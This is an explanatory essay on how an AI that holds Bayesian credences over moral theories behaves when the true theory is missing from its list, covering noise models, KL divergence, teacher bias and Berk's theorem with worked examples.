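# Bayesian moral learning when the true moral theory is not among the hypotheses

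## Credences over moral theories, and how the true one can be missing

A moral theory is a systematic account of which acts are right or wrong, or better or worse, and why. Philosophers have developed many such theories and disagree about which is true. Some philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed that a machine that has to make moral choices should hold a credence in each of several theories rather than rely on one. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the machine's credences would add up to 1.

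An AI might divide its credence among three moral theories. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone impartially. Kantians hold that one must always treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. All three groups condemn most everyday lies and thefts, but they disagree about unusual cases, such as whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others.

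The argument for dividing one's credence among moral theories rests mostly on human fallibility. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that ethics is hard, that equally intelligent and well-read people disagree about it, and that people are generally overconfident. In the experiments they cite, subjects who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

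### Bayes' rule

A credence held before some piece of evidence is a prior, and the credence after it is a posterior. What connects them is the likelihood, the probability that a theory gives to the evidence that in fact turned up. Bayes' rule is then

posterior of a theory = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the theories).

The multiplication raises credence in theories that gave the evidence a high probability relative to those that gave it a low one. The division only makes the posteriors add up to 1 again.

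People disagree about what counts as evidence about morality. MacAskill and his co-authors use "moral information" to mean anything that ought to change one's credence in a fundamental moral claim, whether an experience, an argument or an intuition. Suppose the AI's evidence is other people's judgments. It asks one person about the surgeon, and the person answers that killing the patient would be wrong. The following update uses invented numbers.

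| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the answer "wrong" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Kantian | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Contractualist | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The utilitarian likelihood is 0.30 rather than 0 because even if utilitarianism were true, some people would mistakenly give the answer it rules out. One answer has more than halved the credence in utilitarianism. The posteriors become the priors for the next answer, and this repeats for as long as the AI keeps asking.

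### Machines with moral credences

Bogosian proposed in 2017 that AI systems should be uncertain about morality in this way, and Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a version of the scheme in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They trained language models on examples for utilitarianism, deontology (the family of rule-based theories that includes Kant's) and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and then combined the three outputs. Bogosian had suggested that credences might follow the share of philosophers who endorse each theory. Those shares were between 31 and 37 per cent in a survey of philosophers, so Takeshita and his colleagues gave the theories equal weights and did not change them afterwards.

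In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) used rewards to train agents on small trolley problems, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. The agents' credences are fixed too, and come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. The designer can change them later without retraining the agents, but the agents don't change them themselves. Ecoffet and Lehman leave agents that revise their credences from experience, or derive new theories, for future research.

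In Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025), the credences do change, but in response to the situation rather than to moral evidence. They start as the shares of a population that support each theory, 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology in the paper's example. A small firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time for only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that may save dozens of diabetics, and the other holds an unconscious patient. Because the robot cannot reliably work out the long-run consequences of saving the insulin, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian figure for that room by 0.1, leave the deontological figure alone, and rescale, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the factor of 0.1 measures how well a small robot can apply utilitarianism in a hurry, not whether utilitarianism is true. The credences for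 the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, whereas a credence in the truth of a theory could not differ between two rooms at the same moment.

Two further proposals come closer to learning. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, represent the moral variety of a society with a latent class choice model, a statistical method that sorts people into a small number of classes by the choices they make. The machine learns from data, but only about how people divide. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, describes an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct and so has a motive to find out. In his toy example, the value of eating cake depends on who shot John F. Kennedy, so the agent studies political history. This thought experiment is the nearest of all these designs to an AI that updates moral credences on evidence.

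### When the truth is not on the list

MacAskill and his co-authors work through an example of a person's moral update by Bayes' rule. The head of a foundation is choosing between funding malaria nets and funding a campaign to get laying hens out of cages. She has 99 per cent credence that a cage-free life for a hen has no moral value, and 1 per cent that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. She expects the majority of philosophers to be right about such things 90 per cent of the time. If she reads the literature and finds that the majority favours the second view, her credence in it should rise from 1 per cent to 8.3 per cent.

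If the true figure is a thousandth or a tenth, she can never learn it by Bayes' rule, however much philosophy she reads. Neither figure is on her list, so each has a prior of 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood is still 0. The example includes only two possibilities to keep the sums short, but the AI with three theories has the same problem if a fourth is true.

A learner's hypothesis space consists of the theories to which it gives some credence at the start. Statisticians call it misspecification when none of these hypotheses matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes a model with adjustable parameters as misspecified if no setting of the parameters gives exactly the distribution from which the data came. In the models he has in mind, the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but more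 data generally don't correct misspecification.

In a 1994 textbook, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished M-closed problems (the M is for "model"), in which the learner knows that the truth is on the list, from M-open problems, in which the learner doesn't know this. Jewson uses "M-open" for the most extreme case, in which people keep updating by Bayes' rule even though they know that every model on the list is wrong.

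Misspecification concerns the process that produced the data, and when the data are human judgments, that process includes people's errors. A learner can therefore be misspecified because the true moral theory is missing from its list, or because the theory is on the list but paired with a wrong assumption about how often and in what direction people err. We cannot tell which has happened from a poor fit between theories and judgments alone.

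### Why expect a gap?

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, doubts that most ethicists searching for moral laws would bet that anyone has found one yet. This is only her impression of her colleagues, but the working habits she describes support it. Ethicists propose a principle, someone produces a case in which it gives the wrong answer, and they revise the principle. The index of a single recent book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with variations. If the leading theories still need repair this often, their current versions are probably not final.

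These theories are also recent. Kant published the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* in 1785, and Jeremy Bentham published his main statement of utilitarianism in 1789. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, the source of the contractualist formula above, dates from 1998. Each name also covers several theories. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual consequences and others by those the agent could foresee, so an act can be wrong on one version and right on another. A designer who enters "utilitarianism" on the list has to pick one version, and a list of three entries may well omit the right one. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy would deny that any version is true, because they think morality does not follow exceptionless principles at all.

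Impossibility theorems prove that no moral theory can satisfy every one of a short set of principles that all look right. The true theory must therefore conflict with at least one strong intuition. Philosophers tend to amend or drop theories that do, so they may have dropped the true one or never written it down. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox illustrates the conflict. Begin with a population of very happy people. Adding more people with modestly good lives, without making anyone worse off, does not seem to make the world worse. Then making everyone equally well off, at a level slightly above the new average, seems to make it better. Repeating the two steps often enough produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people refuse to call better than the original world. "We as humans want multiple incompatible things," says Peter Eckersley, then research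 director of the Partnership on AI, in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*. Eckersley took the theorems as a reason to build uncertainty into algorithms.

Still, one of the known theories may simply be true. A utilitarian can consistently accept Parfit's enormous population, and the theorem gives no reason to think her mistaken. The history of moral error also counts for less than one might suppose. MacAskill and his co-authors, with slavery and the subjection of women in mind, write that it would be extremely surprising if ours were the first generation with even broadly the correct moral worldview. But those were failures of common opinion, and John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, argued against the subjection of women when most people took it for granted. Kant thought husbands superior to their wives, but as Powers notes, his principle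 about treating people as ends makes no distinction of sex, so the mistake may be Kant's own and not a flaw in his theory. MacAskill and his co-authors also think that ethics has made significant progress over the last few hundred years.

This reply establishes only a possibility. The AI with three theories needs more than that, because if its credences in them add up to 1, it is certain that one of the three is true. Nobody has an argument for that certainty, and the survey of philosophers doesn't support it. If deontology, consequentialism (the wider family that includes utilitarianism) and virtue ethics are rivals, at most 37 per cent of the profession can have picked the right one. The sensible working assumption for a moral learner is that its problem is M-open.

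### How far a theory is from the data

False theories can be more or less badly off, and the usual measure of how badly is the KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. It is the average log-probability per observation that a hypothesis loses against the true distribution. For a yes/no judgment the formula is short. Let p be the true probability that a person answers "wrong", and q the probability that the theory gives to that answer. Then, with natural logarithms,

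KL(truth || theory) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The result is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the theory gives probability 0 to an answer that people sometimes give.

If 70 per cent of people would call the killing in the surgeon case wrong, none of the three theories in the table predicts the judgments correctly. The contractualist theory gave the answer "wrong" a probability of 0.80, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028. The same calculation gives 0.154 for the Kantian theory and 0.339 for the utilitarian one. The contractualist theory is the closest, meaning that it has the smallest divergence, even though the Kantian theory had the highest credence after the first answer.

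The AI updates its credences in the same way whether or not the true theory is on its list, and the calculation doesn't show which is the case. Where do its credences end up after thousands of answers, and what would a credence of 0.99 in a false theory mean? Would a second AI, with other theories on its list or other cases put to it, reach a different conclusion and be just as certain? The designer might try to make up for the missing theory by mixing the ones on the list, or by reserving some credence for a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. Would either method work, and could the AI ever find out for itself that all its theories are false?

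## How a moral theory becomes a hypothesis that evidence can test

The surgeon example used a likelihood of 0.30 for the answer "wrong" under utilitarianism, but that number doesn't follow from utilitarianism. Although the theory implies that killing one patient to save five is right if no further harm follows, it doesn't imply anything about how a person will answer when an AI asks. To get a probability for the answer, a designer has to add assumptions about people, and the AI's moral conclusions will depend on those assumptions as well as on the theories.

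### From a verdict to a probability

The theory itself supplies a verdict on a described case. The AI works out from the facts which option the theory favours and, for some theories, how strongly. Philosophers call this strength the option's choiceworthiness. For a utilitarian who counts only lives, killing the patient is more choiceworthy than leaving the patient alone by four lives.

People don't always give the verdict that the true theory implies, so the designer also needs a noise model, an assumption that turns a theory's verdicts into probabilities of observed moral judgments. Without one, the AI would have to assume that nobody errs, and a single judgment that conflicts with a theory would permanently reduce its credence to 0. A similar view holds that one counterexample refutes a theory and no number of favourable cases verifies it. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson,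 2023) describes this as the most naive reading of Karl Popper's philosophy of science, and few philosophers of science now accept it.

The crudest noise model is a fixed error rate. If people give the true theory's verdict 90 per cent of the time, a Kantian theory that forbids the killing gives the answer "wrong" a probability of 0.90. The standard choice is the softmax rule, which many researchers call Boltzmann rationality. It makes mistakes rarer as the difference in value grows. For two options A and B,

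P(a person judges A better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

β is the rationality parameter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that people choose at random when β is 0 and come to choose the better option every time as β grows towards infinity.

In the surgeon case, a person who answers "wrong" judges it better to leave the patient alone, which is four lives worse than operating by utilitarianism's measure. With β at 0.21 per life, that answer has a probability of 0.30 under utilitarianism. A designer who trusts people's judgment more might set β at 1. The table shows the AI's credence in utilitarianism after one answer of "wrong". The credence starts at 0.40, and the Kantian and contractualist likelihoods stay at 0.90 and 0.80.

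| β per life, for utilitarianism | Probability of the answer "wrong" | Credence in utilitarianism afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

The theory and the answer are the same in every row. The more the designer trusts people's judgment, the more heavily a single answer counts against a theory that conflicts with it.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the rule to judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In their model, a person gives a weight to each morally relevant feature, such as being young or being a doctor. The weights add up to a value for each outcome, and the formula turns the difference between the two values into the probability of each choice. The model needs no separate β, because doubling every weight has the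 same effect as doubling β. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded answers gives the likelihood. This assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one answer doesn't change the probability of a mistake in the next.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, defend the softmax as the least committal option. If we know only how far people's choices fall short of the best on average, the softmax has the highest entropy of all the distributions that fit, so it adds no further assumption about how people choose. Kim and colleagues also found some support in response times. Across 22,451 judgments from 1,727 people in the United States, respondents tended to take longer when the two options were close in value under the model. Rivals to the softmax include random-utility models, in which people always pick what seems best to them, but the values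 they perceive fluctuate.

The softmax rule suits utilitarianism better than Kantian ethics, because a Kantian can call the killing forbidden without saying how much worse it is than the alternative. The designer must then either invent a number or use a fixed error rate. Bayes' rule always tests a theory together with a noise model, so two AIs with the same Kantian theory could assign different likelihoods to the same answer if their designers made different choices.

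### Moral inquiry as curve fitting

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, treats moral philosophy in this way. He starts with a scientist fitting a curve to measurements. A complicated enough polynomial will pass through every point, but it usually predicts new points badly because it also fits the errors in the old ones. A straight line may miss most of the points and still predict better. A Bayesian scientist considers hypotheses about both the curve and the measurement error, and updates them together.

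In ethics, the curves are moral theories, the measurements are intuitions about cases and principles, and the measurement errors are whatever makes intuitions depart from the moral truth. Beckstead says this is more than an analogy. He thinks intuitions are data and that credences in moral theories should respond to them as data.

How much weight evidence should get depends on how much error one expects in it. If measurements were free of error, a scientist could reject any curve that missed a data point. If her instrument shows "6" whatever it measures, she has only her prior to rely on. Between these extremes, the more error she expects, the more she should rely on her prior.

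The kind of error also matters. If a compass needle swings evenly to both sides of north, anyone who watches it for long enough can find north. Suppose somebody takes a single reading from this compass and resets the needle to swing around that reading. The compass still gives some information about where north is, but watching it for longer only gives a more exact estimate of the wrong direction.

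Beckstead thinks that moral intuition is more like the reset compass. He cites the history of moral error and psychological research on bias, and he thinks philosophers are also prone to error, as when Aristotle endorsed slavery. He concludes that a few counterexamples are not enough to reject an otherwise good theory. Twenty variations on one counterexample are hardly stronger evidence against a theory than the original, because the same bias may lie behind them all. Some counterexamples remain strong. Average utilitarianism implies that adding people to a hell improves it if they suffer slightly less than those already there, since this raises the average. People are rightly confident that extra miserable lives make things worse, and those who liked the theory had probably been thinking about happy populations.

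When an AI learns by asking people, a thousand respondents with the same upbringing may share the same errors, like a thousand readings of one compass. Relying more on the prior is a limited remedy. Beckstead's prior includes hunches, views about the nature of morality, and standards such as simplicity. He suggests that someone who came to expect more moral error might move towards act consequentialism, the simple theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity counts for much in ethics. A theory missing from the list also has a prior of 0, however much weight the prior gets.

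Some philosophers would object to this approach because they regard moral philosophy as a priori, meaning that people do it by reasoning and not by observation. They may think that standards for handling measurements have no place in it. Beckstead questions the premise, but his main reply is that Bayesian reasoning makes sense even in mathematics when the mathematician is fallible. For example, someone who cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous might have a procedure for testing functions one at a time. If the procedure fails 20 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and 100 runs on one function give the answer "continuous" about 80 times, she can be very sure of that answer. Repeating the procedure won't help if it always fails on the same unknown kinds of function.

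This seems right in that a fallible reasoner needs some estimate of her own errors, whatever she is reasoning about. But the mathematician could measure her error rate on functions that others have already settled by proof. Moral philosophers have no such proofs to check intuitions against, so any estimate of how often intuitions are wrong is partly a moral opinion.

### How much weight an intuition deserves

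A debunking argument is meant to lower confidence in a moral belief by explaining where the belief came from, for example natural selection for reproductive success. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo works out how much confidence should fall.

Yeo treats an intuition like the result of a medical test. The true positive rate is the probability that someone has the intuition if the moral claim is true, and the false positive rate is the probability that she has it if the claim is false. With a prior of 0.5 and rates of 0.9 and 0.1, having the intuition raises her credence in the claim to 0.9.

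A debunker might argue that she could easily have had other intuitions if she had grown up elsewhere, even with the same moral facts. If this lowers the true positive rate to 0.5, her credence should fall to 0.83. Or the debunker might argue that she would have had the intuition whatever the moral facts were. If this raises the false positive rate to 0.5, her credence should fall to 0.64. Raising the false positive rate by 0.4 therefore lowers her credence much more than reducing the true positive rate by the same amount, and Yeo proves that the false positive rate has the larger effect whenever the intuition initially supported the claim. If the two rates are equal, the intuition is not evidence either way and her credence returns to 0.5. With a true positive rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.8, the intuition becomes evidence against the claim, and her credence drops to 0.27.

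A debunking argument should lower people's confidence only if they had trusted the intuition too much. It should not change the confidence of someone who had already used rates that treat the intuition as less reliable, or of an AI whose noise model already allows for the problem.

Opponents of debunking sometimes reply with a moral premise. David Enoch argues that evolution tends to produce beliefs that promote survival, and that survival tends to be good, so evolved moral beliefs correlate somewhat with the truth. He may be right, but he uses a moral intuition to estimate how reliable moral intuitions are.

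Yeo's two rates can also describe people who are usually wrong about a case, which the softmax rule cannot. With two options and any β above 0, the softmax gives the better option a probability of more than one half, so it allows for people who are often wrong only if they are right more than half the time.

### Moral models and overfitting

Powers thinks theories can be worth having even if they are false. A moral law, as she uses the term, is a universal principle that helps make acts right or wrong. A moral model only predicts which acts are right or wrong, and it may simplify or leave things out. The Standard Model of particle physics leaves out gravity, but physicists still learn a great deal from it. Her moral example is a utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences. Nobody knows all of an act's consequences in advance, so this utilitarian can use the version of utilitarianism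 that judges acts by their foreseeable consequences as a model, thinking it false as a law but expecting it to predict well.

An AI whose theories are all false could therefore still predict well. But a model can also fit its data too closely, which Powers illustrates with Kant's opinions about marriage. People around Kant found the authority of husbands unremarkable, and adding a clause about male superiority to his principle about treating people as ends makes it match their opinion. (Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.) The altered model also predicts that unequal pay and women's exclusion from public life are acceptable. A model adjusted to fit every judgment also can't help ethicists spot the bad ones.

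Scientists often check for overfitting by holding back some data and testing the finished model on them. Powers is unsure that ethicists have enough good data for this, and notes that a bad moral prediction is harder to recognise than a bad weather forecast. She would rather be selective about the cases. The simple rule that one can harm one person to save many generates both the ordinary trolley case and the one in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It does not obviously generate Frances Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor also threatens the five people in the trolley's path, and the turned trolley would hit a person whose body would then stop the tractor. Powers suggests that if a good model gives a bad result there, perhaps ethicists should not revise the model.

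An AI with a million recorded answers could easily hold some back to test a theory, but the test would only show whether the theory predicts what people say. For example, if the AI had learned from the answers of Kant's neighbours, the clause about husbands would have passed this test.

### Three kinds of misspecification

A moral learner can be misspecified because its hypotheses leave out the true theory, because its noise model is wrong, or because the people who supply the evidence share a bias. These problems can occur together, but each needs a different repair.

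Suppose that people err exactly as the noise model assumes, and that the true theory gives weight to both welfare and rights. If the list contains only a pure welfare theory and a pure rights theory, each will give wrong verdicts in some cases. Changing β will not correct those verdicts, so the AI needs another theory.

Now suppose that the true theory is on the list. It favours option A in some case, and 70 per cent of people agree, but the designer trusts people too much and has assumed that 99 per cent would. A false theory that ranks the two options equally predicts 50 per cent. By the KL formula, the true theory with its bad noise model is 0.778 from the data, and the false theory is 0.082 away. The evidence therefore favours the false theory, although with a lower β the true theory would fit better than the false one.

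Other noise models are harder to fix. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a robot that infers what a simulated person values from their path across a grid. The person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to the only reward they can see. A robot that assumes softmax noise concludes that this reward can't be much smaller than a more distant reward, which the person never considered. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that estimating β from behaviour is useful but cannot always capture a systematic bias.

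Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a slightly wrong noise model can distort the inferred values when the right values are among the candidates. They measured the error in the noise model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. When actions vary continuously, the squared distance between the inferred and true values can exceed half its maximum, however small the error in the noise model. Their proof relies on a contrived case in which the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes.

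Hong and colleagues also proved that the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence. Their main assumption is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the values, and c measures how strongly that function curves. The assumption roughly means that increasing the value of chocolate never turns someone who prefers chocolate towards vanilla. They tested the result on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, so it remains unclear whether moral judgments meet the assumption.

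The remaining possibility is that the teachers, the people whose judgments the AI learns from, are biased, meaning that they tend to err in the same direction on the same kind of case. Suppose that killing the patient really is right, as the utilitarian holds, but that a common aversion to direct killing leads 70 out of 100 people to answer "wrong". Under the utilitarian hypothesis, no value of β fits these answers better than one that treats them as coin tosses, with a probability of 0.50 each. The contractualist theory gives "wrong" a probability of 0.80, which makes the 100 answers about 224 times as likely as they are under utilitarianism. Another hundred answers in the same proportion would square that ratio. With enough of them, the AI becomes nearly certain of the theory that best predicts its teachers' answers, even though that theory is false in this example.

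Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, deliberately produced a similar effect on questions that tempt people into known fallacies. They trained a language model on simulated human preferences, three quarters of which favoured the fallacious answer. The model's accuracy fell from 42.4 per cent to less than 2 per cent, and fixing β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 made almost no difference. They then had a second language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent when they gave suspect preferences less weight.

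The correction depended on the second model recognising the bias. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with training at a fixed β for each of the 21 biases the model detected best, but no more than 1 point higher for the four it detected little better than chance. Horter and colleagues could also check the results against correct answers. In the surgeon case, however, a designer who tells the AI to discount people's aversion to killing has already sided with the utilitarian.

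More data would not remove the need for an assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into values and a planner, which turns the values into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any values and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. Someone who always acts kindly may value kindness and pursue it well, or value cruelty and be perfectly incompetent at pursuing it. The second description is about as simple as the first, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Without a prior over planners, the behaviour has no definite likelihood given the values. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further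 assumption. Similarly, in the surgeon case, the killing may be wrong and 30 per cent of people mistaken, or it may be right and 70 per cent mistaken. Both hypotheses fit the answers equally well, so only the prior can favour one.

### The true distribution of moral data

When the data are moral judgments, the true distribution in the KL formula is the distribution of answers people give, which may differ from the distribution of correct answers. Moral realists and anti-realists can both accept this, but they disagree about what explains the answers.

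Realists, in the sense used here, believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, a theory's closeness to people's answers matters only so far as the answers are a guide to those truths. *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs* (Tilley 2020) discusses the familiar challenge that people can credibly accept moral facts only if those facts explain natural ones. If moral facts neither help to produce people's answers nor correlate with something that does, the answers would have been the same whatever the moral truth was, and the AI would be learning only about psychology.

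Some anti-realists identify morality with idealised preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. They can treat any difference between people's actual answers and the answers they would give under those conditions as teacher bias. Beckstead observes that, on this view, past societies may have made fewer moral errors than it seems, because their members may have lived up to their own standards. He thinks that if the view cannot account for serious moral error in the past, that counts against it.

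Other anti-realists recognise no standard beyond people's actual attitudes. They can still use Bayes' rule to find the theory that best summarises those attitudes, and they can say that someone has misreported her own. But they cannot say that the 70 per cent who condemn the surgeon are all mistaken about a moral fact.

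## What Bayesian updating does when every theory is false

An AI that applies Bayes' rule to a list of false theories usually ends up almost certain of one of them. If the evidence meets certain conditions, that theory is the one closest to the judgments people give, as measured by KL divergence.

Suppose the AI describes acts to people and asks whether each act is permissible. In a rescue case, someone saves a drowning swimmer by taking a stranger's boat without asking. In a promise-breaking case, someone breaks a promise to a friend because doing so brings slightly more happiness overall. The true moral theory permits taking the boat and forbids breaking the promise. People sometimes err, so 90 per cent answer "permissible" in rescue cases and 20 per cent in promise-breaking cases.

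The AI considers two theories, both false. The Outcomes theory says an act is permissible whenever its results are good enough. With its noise model, it assigns "permissible" a probability of 0.9 in rescue cases and 0.7 in promise-breaking cases. The Constraints theory forbids taking people's property and breaking promises, even for a good end. It assigns "permissible" a probability of 0.4 in rescue cases and 0.2 in promise-breaking cases. Outcomes predicts the rescue cases perfectly and the promise-breaking cases badly, and Constraints does the reverse. Sixty per cent of the cases are rescues.

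### Adding up the evidence

With two theories, it is easier to follow the odds than the credences. The odds of Outcomes over Constraints are the credence in Outcomes divided by the credence in Constraints. Each new judgment multiplies these odds by the probability that Outcomes gave to it, divided by the probability that Constraints gave to it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + the sum, over all judgments, of ln(likelihood under Outcomes ÷ likelihood under Constraints).

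When someone calls taking the boat permissible, the log odds of Outcomes over Constraints rise by ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81. When someone calls it impermissible, the log odds fall by 1.79, because that answer has a probability of 0.1 under Outcomes and 0.6 under Constraints. The table shows 100 judgments in exactly the expected proportions.

| Case and answer | Number in 100 | Outcomes | Constraints | Change in log odds, each | Change in log odds, all |
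|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, "permissible" | 54 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.81 | +43.79 |
| Rescue, "impermissible" | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.79 | −10.75 |
| Promise, "permissible" | 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.25 | +10.02 |
| Promise, "impermissible" | 32 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.98 | −31.39 |

The last column adds up to 11.68 before rounding. If the AI began with equal credences, its odds are now about 118,000 to 1 in favour of Outcomes. The AI is then more than 99.99 per cent certain of a false theory, which predicts that 70 per cent of people will excuse the broken promise, although only 20 per cent do.

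The KL divergences explain where this total comes from. Let t be the true probability of a judgment, and let o and c be the probabilities that Outcomes and Constraints give to it. Then

ln(o/c) = ln(t/c) − ln(t/o).

The average of ln(t/c) over the judgments people really give is KL(truth || Constraints), and the average of ln(t/o) is KL(truth || Outcomes). On average, then, one judgment changes the log odds by

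KL(truth || Constraints) − KL(truth || Outcomes).

Outcomes has a divergence of zero on rescue cases and 0.534 on each promise-breaking case. Prom
ise-breaking cases make up 40 per cent of the total, so its average divergence is 0.4 × 0.534, or about 0.214. Constraints has a divergence of zero on promise-breaking cases and 0.551 on each rescue case, so its average is 0.6 × 0.551, or about 0.330. Outcomes is therefore the closest theory, though Constraints would be closest if promise-breaking made up enough of the cases. The difference between the two averages, 0.117, is the average rise per case in the log odds of Outcomes over Constraints.

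By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent quantities from the same source approaches their expected value. The log odds after n cases are therefore roughly ln(prior odds) + 0.117 × n. The odds grow exponentially and typically exceed 10^50 after 1,000 cases.

Real samples vary around these figures. A single judgment can move the log odds by more than 1 in either direction, and over 100 randomly chosen cases the total has an average of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 9.8. Constraints would still be ahead in about 12 per cent of such samples. After 1,000 cases, the chance that Constraints would still be ahead is about 1 in 10,000.

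### What the prior can and cannot do

The prior enters the sum once, while the evidence keeps adding to it. If the AI starts 99 per cent certain of Constraints, the log odds of Outcomes begin at −4.6, and about 40 typical cases bring them to zero. With prior odds of a million to one against Outcomes, it takes about 120 cases.

The true theory has a prior of 0, so its probability stays at 0 however many cases the AI sees. If the AI had given it even a small prior, its log odds relative to Outcomes would rise by 0.214 per case on average, since its own divergence is 0. Starting from odds of a million to one in favor of Outcomes, the two theories would be equally probable after about 65 cases.

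The same reasoning works for any finite list, one pair of theories at a time. If one theory is closer to the data than each of its rivals, its odds against every rival grow without limit, so its credence approaches 1. In the surgeon example, the Kantian theory led after the first answer, although the contractualist theory was the closest. Their divergences differ by 0.125 per answer, which is enough to cancel that lead after about one more typical answer. After 100 answers in the expected proportions, the contractualist theory is ahead of the Kantian theory by about 280,000 to 1.

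Bayesian updating resembles natural selection, as *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes. The hypotheses are competing types in a population, each type's share of the population is its posterior probability, and its fitness is proportional to its likelihood. Selection increases the share of the fittest type present, even if that type is not very fit.

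### Berk's theorem

The general result comes from Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the hypothesis space, the prior, and the true distribution of the data. When the data are independent, it consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

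If the model is correct, the carrier contains only the truth, and the posterior converges on it. The carrier of a wrong model may contain several hypotheses, and Berk also gave an example in which the posterior stays within the carrier but never converges in any sense. *Bayesian plug-in estimators and model selection* illustrates the difficulty with a fair coin and two wrong models that are equally close to it.

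That 2025 post calls the example Berk's paradox. One model puts the probability of heads at 0.45 and the other at 0.55. On average, the evidence favors neither model, so the AI's credence can swing from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other and back. A second paper, Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which the posterior does converge on a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

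The AI could not foresee any of this from its own credences. Shalizi recounts a theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that a Bayesian learner normally gives probability 0 to its beliefs failing to converge on the truth. The AI with two theories is certain that one of them is true, and it expects to learn which from the evidence. Shalizi remarks that this is not wholly reassuring, because the learner may also have given probability 0 to the truth.

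### Infinitely many theories

Many moral learners consider more hypotheses than anyone could list. If a theory balances promises against welfare, every possible weight for promises is a separate hypothesis. Each weight can then have a prior of zero, so the useful question is how much credence ends up near the weight closest to the truth.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to very large hypothesis spaces, including spaces of curves that no finite set of numbers can describe. They proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence and worked out how fast. The main conditions are that the prior puts enough weight on hypotheses almost as close as the closest one and that the space is not too complex. A more complex space slows the concentration.

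Statisticians who fit a curve to measurements often assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that Bayesian updating can still find the right curve if the errors follow some other distribution, much as least squares does. If moral inquiry is like curve fitting, as Beckstead pictures it, an AI could be wrong about how people's errors are distributed and still learn the right moral theory. But the true curve has to be among the hypotheses, and the errors have to average out around it, so the result would not help with a bias that all the teachers share.

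### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

When a Bayesian learner estimates a number, it can report its uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that contains the number with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95 per cent. If the model is correct and the sample is large, these intervals also have the right coverage, meaning that about 95 per cent of the intervals computed from many repeated samples contain the true value.

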